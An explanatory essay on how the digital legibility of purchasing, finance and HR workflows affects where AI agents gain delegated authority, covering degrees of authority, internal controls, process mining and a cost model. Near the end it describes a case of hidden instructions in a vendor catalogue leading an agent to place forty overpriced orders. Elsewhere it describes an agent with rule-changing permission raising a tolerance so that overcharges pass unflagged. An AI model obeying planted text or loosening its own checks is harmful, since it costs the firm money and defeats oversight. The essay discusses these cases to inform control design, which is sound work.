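# How the digital legibility of a workflow affects where AI agents first gain delegated authority

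## Delegated authority and the life of a purchase

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions, such as changing a record or sending a message, over several steps. A system that finds an unpaid bill, compares it with the order and schedules the payment is an agent, while a chatbot that only answers a question about the bill is not. Organisations now connect agents to their accounting, purchasing and staff-management software, and for each connection someone has to decide what the agent may do and whose approval it needs first.

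It is plausible that agents will receive real permissions first where work is already digitised and logged, as it is in much of purchasing, human resources and finance operations. Such workflows have high digital legibility: their state, rules, actions and results exist in a form that software can read and act on. They also have controls that predate AI agents. This raises the empirical question of whether agents do gain authority there first, and the oversight question of whether the existing controls are enough to supervise them. Confirming the first would not settle the second, since a workflow can be easy for software to operate and still be hard to supervise.

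### Agents, authority and systems of record

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that "agent" has no settled definition and instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent's inner workings as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, such as a new invoice in a queue, and retrieves whatever it has stored about the matter. Its language model then proposes an action. A separate check tests the proposal against the format the tool requires and the organisation's policies. If the proposal passes, the tool carries it out, and the result feeds into the next round. The model's proposals are partly random, so the same invoice can lead to different actions on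 different runs, whereas an ordinary accounting program applies a rule that a programmer wrote in advance.

Delegated authority is permission to take actions that bind the organisation, within stated limits, on behalf of someone who remains answerable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the distinctions made in classical models of delegation, which predate AI agents: who may delegate, what they may delegate, whether they share the authority or give it away, how far down a chain people may pass it, and how they take it back. The same paper warns that delegation to agents is often implicit. If an employee lets an agent work under her own login, the agent can do everything her account can do, though nobody decided that it should. For explicit delegation, IMDA's rule of thumb is that users should not be able to give an agent more permission than they hold, and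 that the organisation should record the delegation clearly.

The systems the agent can write to matter as much as the actions it can take. A system of record is the database an organisation treats as the official account of a matter, such as its accounting or personnel system. Other people and programs rely on its contents, so a wrong figure in the accounting system can lead to a payment, while the same figure in somebody's private spreadsheet is a nuisance.

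### Five degrees of authority

An organisation can let an agent into a workflow to very different extents:

1. Read: the agent may look up records but change nothing.
2. Draft: it may prepare an order, a message or an accounting entry, which has no effect until a person sends or posts it.
3. Act after approval: it carries out the action itself, once a person has agreed to that particular action.
4. Act alone within limits: it acts without asking, up to an amount or within a category that someone fixed beforehand.
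5. Change the limits or rules: it may alter the amounts, tolerances, permissions or approval routes that govern its own actions or those of others.

Drafting and acting after approval look almost alike from the outside, since a person decides every case in both, but they require different permissions on the agent's account. An agent that only drafts has no permission to post, so if the approval step fails, the draft stays unposted. An agent that acts after approval already has that permission, and only the approval step prevents it from posting without a person's decision.

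At the fourth degree people stop seeing individual cases. IMDA illustrates the shift with payments. Under one arrangement the agent needs approval before making any payment, and under a looser one it needs approval only for payments above a set amount. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) supports standing permissions of this kind for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. It treats the right to grant permissions, which it calls "meta-permissions", as a separate matter, because an agent may be competent at a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are competent or trustworthy. Something similar applies throughout the fifth degree, since skill at processing invoices is no evidence of good judgement about how strict the invoice rules should be.

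Most published scales instead measure how closely a person is involved. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), a recent and influential example, names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request, while an observer can only watch.

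Autonomy in this sense can vary independently of authority. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which may run unsupervised in the background all day but can affect almost nothing. Another agent may have many powerful tools but stop for feedback before using them. Similarly, an agent in an accounts department may read ten thousand invoices overnight and write a summary entirely by itself, yet have no authority to pay any of them.

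For this reason, the statement that a company "uses AI agents in finance" is uninformative, since it covers both a firm whose agent looks up invoice dates and one whose agent releases payments. One agent can also have different degrees of authority for different actions, such as reading contracts freely, drafting letters to suppliers and paying small bills alone. An agent's ability does not determine its authority either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. These measure how well an agent performs, not how much a particular employer lets it do. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weaker one run alone if the task is simple and well scoped. Evidence about where agents hold authority therefore has to specify the action and the conditions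 on it.

### Forty pumps

Suppose a manufacturing firm needs 40 pumps, and its supplier quotes €210 each, or €8,400 before tax. The purchase goes through a sequence of steps that is much the same in most firms of any size. At each step, a person or program acts and leaves an entry in the system of record.

| Step | Who acts | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Maintenance engineer | 40 pumps, the reason, the engineer's account, the time |
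| Approval | Plant manager, who may approve up to €10,000 | The decision, the manager's account, the time |
| Order | Buyer in the purchasing department | Supplier, 40 pumps at €210, total €8,400, an order number |
| Delivery receipt | Warehouse clerk, after counting | 40 pumps received, the date, the order number |
| Invoice | Supplier sends it; a clerk in accounts payable, the office that handles suppliers' bills, enters it | 40 pumps at €220.50, total €8,820 |
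| Three-way match | Accounting program | Quantity agrees; price 5% too high; invoice flagged |
| Exception | Accounts payable clerk, with the buyer | Who decided, when, what they decided, and perhaps why |
| Payment | Finance manager | Amount, bank account, date, the account that released it |

In a three-way match, the firm checks that the order, delivery receipt and invoice agree before it pays. Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation*, the manual page for one widely sold accounting program, describes how the program compares the invoice's unit price with the order's and its quantity with the receipt's. Small price differences are common, so a firm sets a tolerance. Here it is 2%, which allows a price of up to €214.20 a pump, or €8,568 in all. The invoice is for €8,820, which is €420 more than the order and €252 more than the tolerance allows. It therefore becomes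 an exception, a case that the standard rules do not settle and that goes to someone for judgement.

Firms can choose how strict the match is. In Microsoft's program, the price tolerance is zero by default, but a firm can set different tolerances for particular items and suppliers. It can also require approval before anyone posts an invoice with a discrepancy, or have the program show a warning and let the clerk post it anyway. In Sage Intacct, according to its *Match tolerances overview*, users with the right permission can either correct the difference or accept it and let the invoice proceed. Two firms that both use a three-way match may therefore have quite different protection against an overcharge.

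The match also does not explain the €420. The supplier may have raised its prices in the spring, with the buyer agreeing by telephone. The order may have carried an old price, or the supplier may have made a typing error or overcharged deliberately. Each of these calls for a different response, but the three documents would be the same in every case, so the clerk has to check the contract or ask the buyer. This is the gap between recording an action and verifying that it was right.

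An agent could enter here with any of the five degrees of authority. With permission to read, it collects the order, receipt, invoice and contract and reports a difference of €10.50 a pump. With permission to draft, it also drafts a letter asking the supplier for a corrected invoice, and the clerk decides whether to send it. If it may act after approval, it proposes a step and carries it out once the clerk agrees. If it may accept differences of up to €500 on its own, it can pass the invoice for payment without anyone reviewing the €420 difference. With a limit of €250, it would have to hand the case to a person.

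An agent with permission to change the rules could also raise the tolerance from 2% to 5%. Microsoft's program flags only differences that exceed the tolerance, and the €8,820 invoice is exactly 5% above the order, so a comparable rule would no longer flag it. Later invoices with the same overcharge would also pass without anyone approving them, and each would look like a normal purchase in the records.

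### Controls for people and for fixed programs

Several people handle the purchase by design. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, sets out the usual reasons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, issues these standards. They bind federal agencies, but private firms use the same controls.

Access control rules specify what each account may read or change. The warehouse clerk's account can record a delivery but cannot create an order or release a payment. GAO asks managers to match access rights to each person's responsibilities and to update them promptly when someone changes jobs or leaves.

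Segregation of duties means that no single person may carry out all the steps needed to commit and hide an error or fraud. If the buyer could also record deliveries and release payments, he could order pumps from a friend's company, record a delivery that never came, and pay for it, and all three documents would match. The three-way match therefore depends on the independence of the people who supply its documents. GAO separates authorising a transaction from processing and recording it, from reviewing it, and from handling the goods or money. This separation also helps catch honest mistakes, because a second person has a chance to notice them. GAO acknowledges that two employees who collude can still defeat the rule.

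An approval chain is the sequence of people who must agree before an action takes effect, and it usually depends on the amount or type of transaction. The plant manager's approval limit of €10,000 covers the pumps, while an order for €30,000 would also need approval from, say, the finance director. GAO suggests approval at several levels for riskier transactions.

The audit trail is the set of records that someone can later use to reconstruct who did what, and on what authority. For the pumps, it is roughly the right-hand column of the table, linked by the order number. An auditor who wonders two years later why the firm paid €8,820 for an €8,400 order can use the trail to find the person who accepted the difference and ask them.

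These controls were designed for staff and fixed programs. The Green Book calls for transactions to be authorised and executed "only by persons acting within the scope of their authority", and much of the rest of it, too, assumes people who have jobs, receive training, and would need to collude with someone to get round a divided process. GAO also describes automated approvals that authorise lower-risk transactions with no human involved. If the pump invoice had been for €8,500, the accounting program could have approved it this way. Software has in effect held the fourth degree of authority for years, but under a rule that a manager could read beforehand, and with flagged cases going to a person.

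An agent fits neither description well. It chooses its own steps, as an employee does, but has no job to lose. Its choices may also depend on text that an outsider wrote, such as a supplier's covering letter. IMDA observes that existing authorisation systems mostly use fixed, predefined permissions and that authentication systems mostly assume one unique individual behind each identity. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that an agent needs its own identity, rather than impersonating a user or a conventional program, while still working from the organisation's existing access policies.

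How to do this in practice remains open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to give an agent only the rights its task requires ("least privilege") when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. They also asked how to trace those actions back to the person who authorised them. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies and, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still collecting comments.

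## What a digital record must contain before an agent can act on it

Even with its own identity and suitable permissions, an agent can work only with what an organisation keeps in a form that software can read. The term for this, "legibility", comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how government officials took local practices that outsiders could not follow, such as customs of land tenure or naming, and fitted them to a standard grid that they could record and monitor from the centre.

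His main example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber the crown's forests would yield. Assistants walked through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree. They then subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the number they had started with to get the number of trees of each size. Foresters combined these counts with calculations of the wood in a standard tree to produce tables, which let a chief forester estimate the yield from his office. Foresters later replanted the forests to suit the tables, with a single species of the same age in straight rows. Inexperienced crews could manage these new forests by following a few standard rules.

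The tables covered only what affected timber revenue. They left out the fodder, firewood and medicines that villagers took from the forest, and the undergrowth, insects and birds that helped keep the soil fertile. The first crop of spruce grew very well, but later ones did worse, and Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30% within two or three generations of trees. He accepts that simplification also made public-health measures and relief for the poor possible, but he objects to schemes that leave no room for practical knowledge. In a work-to-rule strike, for instance, workers can nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly, because the rules never contained everything the job requires.

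Scott thought the argument applied to large firms too, except that a firm's simplifications have to pay for themselves. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes how residents of several Connecticut towns each call their own road to Durham "the Durham Road". Neighbours understand the name, but an ambulance dispatcher needs to hear "Route 77". Similarly, everyone in a factory may know which pumps are "the ones for the wash line", but the accounting program needs an order number. Like the dispatcher, software lacks this local knowledge, and it has only the identifiers and facts that somebody has entered.

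### Six parts of a legible workflow

For an agent to act on a record, and for anyone to check its actions afterwards, the workflow needs a readable current state, written rules, an interface for acting, a recorded result, attribution to an account and a way to undo the action. The purchase of the 40 pumps has most of these, though not at every step.

An agent must be able to find out the current state of the work. For the pumps, that means an order for 40 at €210, a delivery of 40, an invoice for €8,820 and no payment yet. The record must be up to date as well as readable. If the warehouse clerk counts the pumps on Monday but doesn't enter the delivery until Thursday, an agent that checks on Tuesday will find an invoice for pumps that appear not to have arrived.

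Software can apply a rule only if it is written down. The 2% price tolerance and the plant manager's €10,000 limit are numbers in the program's settings. The buyer may have an equally firm rule of accepting small overcharges from this supplier because it delivers at short notice, but an agent has no access to that rule if he has never recorded it.

An agent needs an interface to act on a record. Many business programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can send, such as one that posts an invoice against an order. Without an API, an agent may be able to click and type on screens made for people, which is slower and can fail when the layout changes.

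The record must also include the result of the agent's action. Suppose the agent releases a payment and the bank rejects it because the account number is out of date. If the accounting program receives the rejection, the agent can pass the case to someone who can check the number. If the rejection arrives by post, the agent may report that the payment was made.

Attribution means that each entry records the account that made it. If three clerks share a login, nobody can trace an entry to one of them, and an agent working under a clerk's login creates the same problem.

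The way to undo an action differs from step to step. The buyer can usually cancel the order until the supplier ships the pumps, and a clerk can reverse a posted invoice with a counter-entry. Once the money has reached the supplier, the firm largely depends on the supplier to return it. Undoing an entry also does not always undo the event it records. For example, deleting a delivery receipt does not remove the 40 pumps from the warehouse.

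A process can have some of these parts and lack others. The firm's contract with the pump supplier, for example, may be a scan of a signed paper document. The scan is digital but not structured, because no field holds the price and no link connects it to the order. An accounting program that expects a number in a field cannot use the file. An agent built on a language model can read it and find the figure of €210, so a good deal of material that was not legible before now is. But the agent still gets a passage of text rather than a record of the current state. A later amendment may be in the buyer's mailbox, and a clause that allows "reasonable" annual increases needs interpretation before anyone can compare it with an invoice.

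The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposal for structuring and recording joint work by people and agents, includes a more serious case from a drug factory. An agent monitoring a sterile filling line detects that the air pressure difference in one enclosure fell to 8.2 millibar for six minutes, below the minimum of 10. The pressure readings are in one database, the deviation report is in another, and the shift leader's note is on a management board. The batch record is split between a printed file and the factory's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the shared software a firm uses for its orders, stock and accounts. The agent can measure the drop to a tenth of a millibar, but the decision to release the batch depends on all four sources.

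### Event logs and process mining

Many business systems keep past steps as well as the current state, and from these an organisation can compile an event log. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, define an event by three attributes that must always have a value: a case identifier, an activity and a time. Logs may also hold the person or device responsible and data such as an amount, as *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) explains in its account of XES, a standard format for event logs. Part of the log for the pumps might look like this, with the order number as the case:

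| Case | Activity | Time | Account | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45127 | Create order | 3 March, 09:12 | buyer02 | €8,400 |
| 45127 | Record delivery | 17 March, 14:05 | warehouse07 | |
| 45127 | Record invoice | 19 March, 10:31 | payables03 | €8,820 |
| 45127 | Accept price difference | 20 March, 16:48 | payables03 | €420 |
| 45127 | Release payment | 2 April, 11:00 | finance01 | €8,820 |

Process mining is a set of methods for reconstructing a process from such rows. The software groups the rows by case and sorts them by time, which gives one sequence of activities per case. It then counts how often one activity directly follows another across all cases and draws the result as a graph with arrows. This is called process discovery, and the graph shows the process as staff recorded it, which may differ from what the manual prescribes. In conformance checking, an analyst compares the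 recorded sequences with the official process.

A common measure of the agreement is fitness, which runs from 0 to 1. Rafiei and colleagues give a sample log with three orders. The official process allows the delivery and the invoice to come in either order, but both must precede the payment. Two of the orders comply. In the third, the firm paid at 17:00 and recorded the delivery at 17:30. To score this case, the software looks for the cheapest way to line up the recorded sequence with a permitted one, and each step that appears on only one side adds to the cost. If every such mismatch costs 1, the third order costs 2, since the delivery is missing before the payment and superfluous after it. *Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) gives the formula:

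fitness of a case = 1 − (cost of the best alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

In the worst case, no steps match, so all five recorded steps and all five official steps count as mismatches, for a total of 10. The third order has 2 mismatches, so its fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, and the average fitness over the three orders is about 0.93.

Fitness does not measure how serious a deviation is. Rafiei and colleagues also align a sequence in which "send order request" comes after the delivery and the invoice. It has two mismatches and a fitness of 0.8, the same as the sequence in which payment comes before delivery. The late order request may only mean that somebody made the entry late, while paying for goods before they arrive can lose the firm money. Analysts can weight serious mismatches more heavily, but someone has to decide which ones are serious.

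Real purchasing logs are much less tidy than the sample. *BPI Challenge 2019*, a dataset that a multinational paint company released for research, contains 1,595,923 events across 251,734 order lines, produced by 607 human and 20 automated accounts. The company described four ways of handling an order line, but *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling* counted 11,973 different sequences of steps. The most common sequence, with five steps, accounted for 79,487 lines, a little under a third. The paper also found 1,704 sequences in which an invoice was entered or settled before the delivery, although the rule for those items required the delivery first.

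Their analysis also found gaps in several of the six parts. The earliest event was dated 1948 and the latest April 2020, more than a year after the data was released. Some events had no account attached. Several accounts labelled as human behaved so uniformly that the analysts doubted they belonged to people. Where an order line had several deliveries and several invoices, Gutermuth and colleagues could not tell which invoice belonged to which delivery, and had to estimate 54,877 of the 708,415 time intervals they measured. The company's own systems may hold the missing links, but if they do not, an agent deciding whether to pay one of those invoices would face the same uncertainty, even though firms digitised this area of business long ago.

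The case number itself causes part of the difficulty. One delivery may contain goods from two orders, and in the paint company's data a single order line for rent can have twelve monthly invoices. Van der Aalst (2025), in *No AI Without PI!*, argues that forcing such events into one case distorts them. He recommends "object-centric" logs, in which one event can refer to an order, an invoice and a customer at once. He also reports that the data for a single process is often spread across dozens of systems. Van der Aalst is affiliated with Celonis, which sells process-mining software, so he has an interest in his title's conclusion that AI in business depends on "process intelligence". However, the problem with case numbers is also visible in the paint company's data.

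### Work that leaves no entry

The three-way match did not explain the €420 difference in the pump purchase, and even a flawless log would not. The log would show that the account payables03 accepted the difference at 16:48 on 20 March, but not the buyer's telephone call to the supplier, the email in which a colleague vouched for the new price, or the favour the supplier did the firm last winter.

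This limits what software can infer from a log alone. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which a language model searched part of the paint company's log for undesired behaviour. Among other things, the model flagged the deletion of an order line, on the grounds that a deletion works against completing the order. The flag may be correct, but a careful buyer would also delete a line on noticing that a colleague had already ordered the same item. The paper acknowledges that the true deviations in this log are unknown, so the model's findings could only be judged for plausibility. Conversely, a sequence that matches the official process may conceal a bad decision.

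Workarounds make the record misleading as well as incomplete. *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms* (2025) traces many of them to forms that do not fit the facts. For example, if an order form requires a delivery date that the supplier has not given, the buyer may type 31 December to continue, and nothing in the record shows an agent that the date is made up. According to the same paper, some workarounds disappear once the obstacle is removed, while others become part of an organisation's routine. Researchers can find some workarounds by comparing logs or keystrokes with the intended process, but a false but plausible date would pass that comparison. The paper notes that detection often relies on interviews and case studies.

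Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells AI agents for purchasing, is reported to estimate that about 80% of the work in corporate purchasing takes place outside systems of record (鲍, *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 2026). The source is a Chinese report on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, and the estimate is loose. In the transcript, Keil says only that most of the work takes place outside these systems. He uses the 80% figure for the part of invoice processing that involves dealing with discrepancies and other problems. Keil also has a commercial interest in the claim, since Lio has a larger market if existing systems leave out more of the work. The podcast's host shares that interest because a16z is an investor in Lio, as *Investing in Lio* (Amble, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) explains.

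Keil's example is more informative than his percentage. Some 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets may lie behind a single line in an ERP system for $8,000 of aluminium. The emails and spreadsheets are outside the system of record, but an agent with permission can open them. It has no access to what happened in the meetings unless someone took minutes or recorded them. Work outside the system of record therefore includes both work that better access would make legible and work that left no record anywhere.

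*AI Is Automating the Job Procurement Was Never Supposed to Have* (Global Supply Chain Council and Lehman, 2026) quotes two practitioners on what digital records do and don't contain in their own jobs. Jenson G Sam, an analyst who collects quotations from suppliers, found that AI could identify a part's manufacturer from its number, extract its specifications and check it against several distributors' listings. He still had to ask a person why a price had changed since the last quotation. Cengiz Gezer, who places buyers inside Chinese factories, says no system records whether another customer has already booked a factory's real capacity. Two individual accounts can't show how much information goes unrecorded overall, but both men say the missing information comes from conversations, which is consistent with the 30 meetings in Keil's example.

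### Making more work recordable

A firm that wants to delegate more can change the work to suit the record, as the foresters replanted to suit their tables. It might forbid purchases without an order, or require the clerk to select "agreed increase", "typing error" or "other" as the reason before accepting a price difference. Software can then sort and count the reasons, and one attraction is that checking costs less. But people adapt to what an organisation measures. Scott describes a French tax on doors and windows, which officials used as a proxy for the size of a house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. A clerk whose manager dislikes exceptions may likewise learn to choose the reason that attracts the fewest questions.

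Redesign can also fail because of the state of the existing data. Seema Amble, a partner at a16z, said on the podcast with Keil that one Fortune 500 company spent months building its own system for collecting customers' debts, then gave up because its data was too poor and keeping the records of several ERP systems aligned cost too much. As a remedy, Van der Aalst proposes a common format, so that a process would generate the same kind of event data whether a firm runs it in SAP or Oracle, two widely used ERP products. CHAP would also record people's own contributions. In the drug factory, it would capture the shift handover, the review of the pressure drop, and the signature of the person responsible for the batch.

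Logs can also supply rules that nobody wrote down. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) proposes building agents from records of past work. One method it describes, declarative process mining, extracts constraints such as "a review must come before a release" and leaves the rest of the sequence open. Experts would not have to spell out everything they do, but their bad habits would carry over along with the good ones. For example, a method that treated the paint company's log as a model of correct practice might classify the rule about deliveries as optional because of the 1,704 early invoices.

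Software companies are building interfaces for agents. *Is Software Losing Its Head?* (Amble, Burger and Sinofsky, 2026) discusses "headless" products, whose main users would be agents sending commands instead of people looking at screens. It cites Headless 360, from the customer-database company Salesforce, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which agents can find and use a program's functions. Such interfaces make it easier to read the current state and act on it, but they do not add a missing reason to a record or make a payment reversible. a16z's *The Incumbents Are Coming* describes another limit, which is that a job such as resolving a customer's complaint crosses several applications, teams and even companies, while each vendor starts from the one record it owns. The firm has an interest in this argument because it backs start-ups that compete with those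 vendors, but the drug factory's four sources for one decision illustrate the same problem.

A more intrusive approach is to record what employees do on their screens. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool, the Model Capability Initiative, that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks as training data. The company argued that agents need real examples of how people carry out everyday computer tasks (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the tool. Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that the company would grant every request. Later in June, Meta decided to pause the programme over security concerns, for an unknown period (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates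 security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*).

Such recording could capture steps that never reach a system of record. In the pump case, it might show the clerk opening the contract and searching an old email before accepting the difference, but it would miss the telephone call. Meta's stated aim, though, was to teach models how people use computers in general, which differs from documenting one firm's workflow so that an agent can take it over. The opposition was predictable with either aim. Van der Aalst lists resistance among the standard obstacles to process mining, because process mining exposes problems and undesirable behaviour. Scott describes local elites who deliberately kept their communities opaque to the state.

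### Five workflows compared

The table below scores five workflows on each of the six parts (2 = largely present, 1 = partly present, 0 = largely absent). The scores are judgements about a typical large firm with modern software, not measurements, and many firms would differ by a point on some of them.

| Workflow | Current state | Written rules | Interface | Recorded result | Attribution | Undo |
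|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Invoice matching | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave requests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supplier negotiation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Programmers keep their code in version-control systems, which store every earlier version and the account that made each change. Automated tests show within minutes whether a change has broken something, and a single command can restore the previous version, but not customer data that faulty code has deleted. The rules score only 1 because tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

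Invoice matching has the most explicit rules of the five. It loses a point for attribution because of blank and doubtful accounts like those in the paint company's log, and another for reversibility because of what happens after payment.

*BPI Challenge 2020* (van Dongen, 2020) contains logs of university travel claims, which closely resemble leave requests. Each claim passes from the employee to the travel administration and then to the budget owner. A leave system can likewise record each person's remaining days and each approval. But the manager usually decides whether a team can spare someone in the week before an audit, and no setting in the system contains that answer.

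In a negotiation, the system of record may include the last price and the signed contract, but it rarely includes the supplier's real alternatives or the reasons for a concession. An agent can send offers by email, but if it reveals how much the firm is willing to pay, it can't undo that with a later message.

Dismissal has the most uneven scores. A personnel system may let an administrator end someone's employment, pay and building access with one form, which an agent could fill in as easily as a leave request. The file may also contain the contract, the absences and any formal warnings. But much of what decides whether a dismissal is justified, such as what happened in an incident or whether a warning was fair, comes from conversations and people's memories of them. The administrator who submits the form may have had no part in the decision. Restoring the entry the next day would reopen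 the employee's accounts, but the firm would already have told her she was dismissed.

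## How records change the cost of delegating a task

A workflow can score well on all six parts of legibility and still not be worth handing to an agent. An agent saves staff time, but the firm then has to run it, check its work and correct its mistakes. Good records reduce most of these costs, which is the main reason to expect delegation to begin where work is already digitised. How much records reduce the costs, and whether that is enough to justify delegation, depends on the task.

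### Four costs that records lower

An agent needs background information before it can do useful work. If the order number links a pump order to its delivery receipt, invoice and contract, the agent can retrieve all four with a few commands. But if the contract is in the buyer's mailbox, somebody has to find it and send it to the agent, which may take longer than settling the invoice by hand.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found indirect evidence that delegating complex work requires disproportionately more background information. The report analysed a million exchanges in which business customers' own software called Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These customers pay for both the text they send (input) and the text they receive (output), so they have a reason to send no more background than a task needs. Across tasks, 1% more input went with only 0.38% more output,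 and longer outputs mostly belonged to more complex tasks. Anthropic inferred that scattered or undigitised information may be holding back the automation of complex work. However, the data cover only tasks that customers ran, not those they gave up for lack of information.

Digital records also make it cheaper for a firm to have an agent act, because the agent can enter the result itself. Where the official record is a paper file, a person still has to write down the result, so the firm saves only part of the labour. An accounting program can also prevent some errors by rejecting an agent's command to post an invoice if a field is missing.

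Records make a result easier to check because they give the reviewer something to compare it with. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and that preparation can widen the difference. With an answer key, for example, anyone can check a proposed answer to a competition maths problem. For an invoice, the order and the delivery receipt work as an answer key, which the buyer and the warehouse clerk wrote before the invoice arrived. Some tests of AI agents use records in the same way. *DelegateEval* (2026) describes one, AppWorld, that inspects the state of the applications after the agent finishes to see whether it completed the task and whether it changed anything else. The second check would find an agent that paid the right invoice but also overwrote the supplier's address.

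Finally, records make mistakes easier to fix. Once someone finds a wrong entry, a log shows which other entries the same account made in the same way, and the firm can correct them together. Without a log, staff have to search for those entries and may not know when they have found them all.

These savings matter more with an agent than with a clerk, because the firm has fewer other ways to control an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts from Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 economic theory of delegation. In that theory, an employer can monitor the people it delegates to, constrain them, or use pay to align their interests with its own, and it bears whatever loss remains. Incentive pay doesn't influence an AI agent. Yet even if the agent has no interests of its own, as the book assumes, its decisions can differ from what the firm wanted, because its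 instructions are incomplete or because it acts on information the firm would have rejected. The firm therefore has to rely on monitoring and built-in constraints, which both depend on records.

### The net gain from one case

For a single case, such as one invoice, the net gain from using an agent is roughly:

G = w − c − v·h − p(1−d)L − p·d·r

Here w is the cost of having a person handle a case, and c is the cost of running the agent on it. Staff review a share v of cases, at a cost of h per review. The agent makes an error in a share p of cases. A person or an automatic check catches the error in time with probability d, and the firm then pays r to repair it. Otherwise the firm bears the loss L.

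The figures in these three examples are illustrative. Suppose a clerk costs a firm with good records €6 per invoice, and an agent costs it €0.30. Staff review one invoice in ten, at €2 per review. The agent gets 2% of invoices wrong. The firm catches 90% of those errors and spends €10 repairing each, while each error it misses costs €300. A second firm does the same work but keeps poor records. A review there costs €5 because the reviewer has to search for documents, and the firm catches only 30% of errors in time. In the third example, the first firm lets the agent change suppliers' bank details. The agent makes an error in only 0.2% of these cases, but the firm catches just half of the errors, and each one it misses sends €40,000 to the wrong account.

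| Per case | Invoices, good records | Invoices, poor records | Bank details, good records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human handling saved, w | €6.00 | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| Running the agent, c | −€0.30 | −€0.30 | −€0.30 |
| Reviews, v·h | −€0.20 | −€0.50 | −€0.20 |
| Errors missed, p(1−d)L | −€0.60 | −€4.20 | −€40.00 |
| Repairs, p·d·r | −€0.18 | −€0.06 | −€0.01 |
| Net gain, G | €4.72 | €0.94 | −€34.51 |

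Good records are worth €3.78 per invoice here, with nearly all of that coming from catching more errors and only €0.30 from cheaper reviews. Better detection also raises the loss per missed error at which using the agent breaks even, from about €367 with poor records to €2,660 with good ones.

The comparison probably overstates the gain for the firm with poor records, since it assumes that the agent makes no more mistakes there. If missing background doubled the error rate to 4%, the gain of €0.94 would become a loss of €3.32. The detection rate of 90% is realistic only if automatic checks, such as the three-way match, catch most errors themselves or direct reviewers to the suspicious invoices. Reviewers who picked a tenth of the invoices at random would see only about a tenth of the errors.

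The record of a change to bank details may be complete, showing who asked for it, when, and both account numbers. But a fraudster who writes in the supplier's name leaves much the same record as the supplier would. To break even, the firm would have to catch about 93% of errors instead of half. It could have someone phone the supplier about every change, but at €5 a call, the gain would be at most €0.68 even if the calls caught every error.

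An average loss of €40 per change also poorly describes what the firm would experience, which is one loss of €40,000 in every thousand changes. A firm that makes 200 changes a year would see such a loss about once every five years, and might conclude in the meantime that the agent was working perfectly.

The negative result also depends on an assumption about people. The formula includes the cost of the agent's errors but treats €6 as the full cost of human handling. If the clerk were fooled as often as the agent, human handling would cost about €46 per change, and the agent would be €5.50 cheaper. Keeping a person on this task therefore makes sense only if the person does something the agent doesn't, such as calling a number already on file. Under that assumption, records good enough to justify delegating invoice matching are not good enough to justify delegating changes to bank details,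 because the stakes are higher.

### Repeated errors and misplaced incentives

The formula treats each case as a separate chance of error, whereas an agent may make the same mistake many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent allowed to reorder up to 50,000 rupees of supplies at a time. A page in one vendor's catalogue contains hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows them and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread a page would probably have placed one bad order. Someone who checked the agent's log daily could have noticed the problem after one or two orders.

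To account for this, the book lets harm grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If a is that share, R the cost of one review, H the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β the rate at which errors spread, the cost per action is:

T(a) = R(1−a) + H·a(1+βa)

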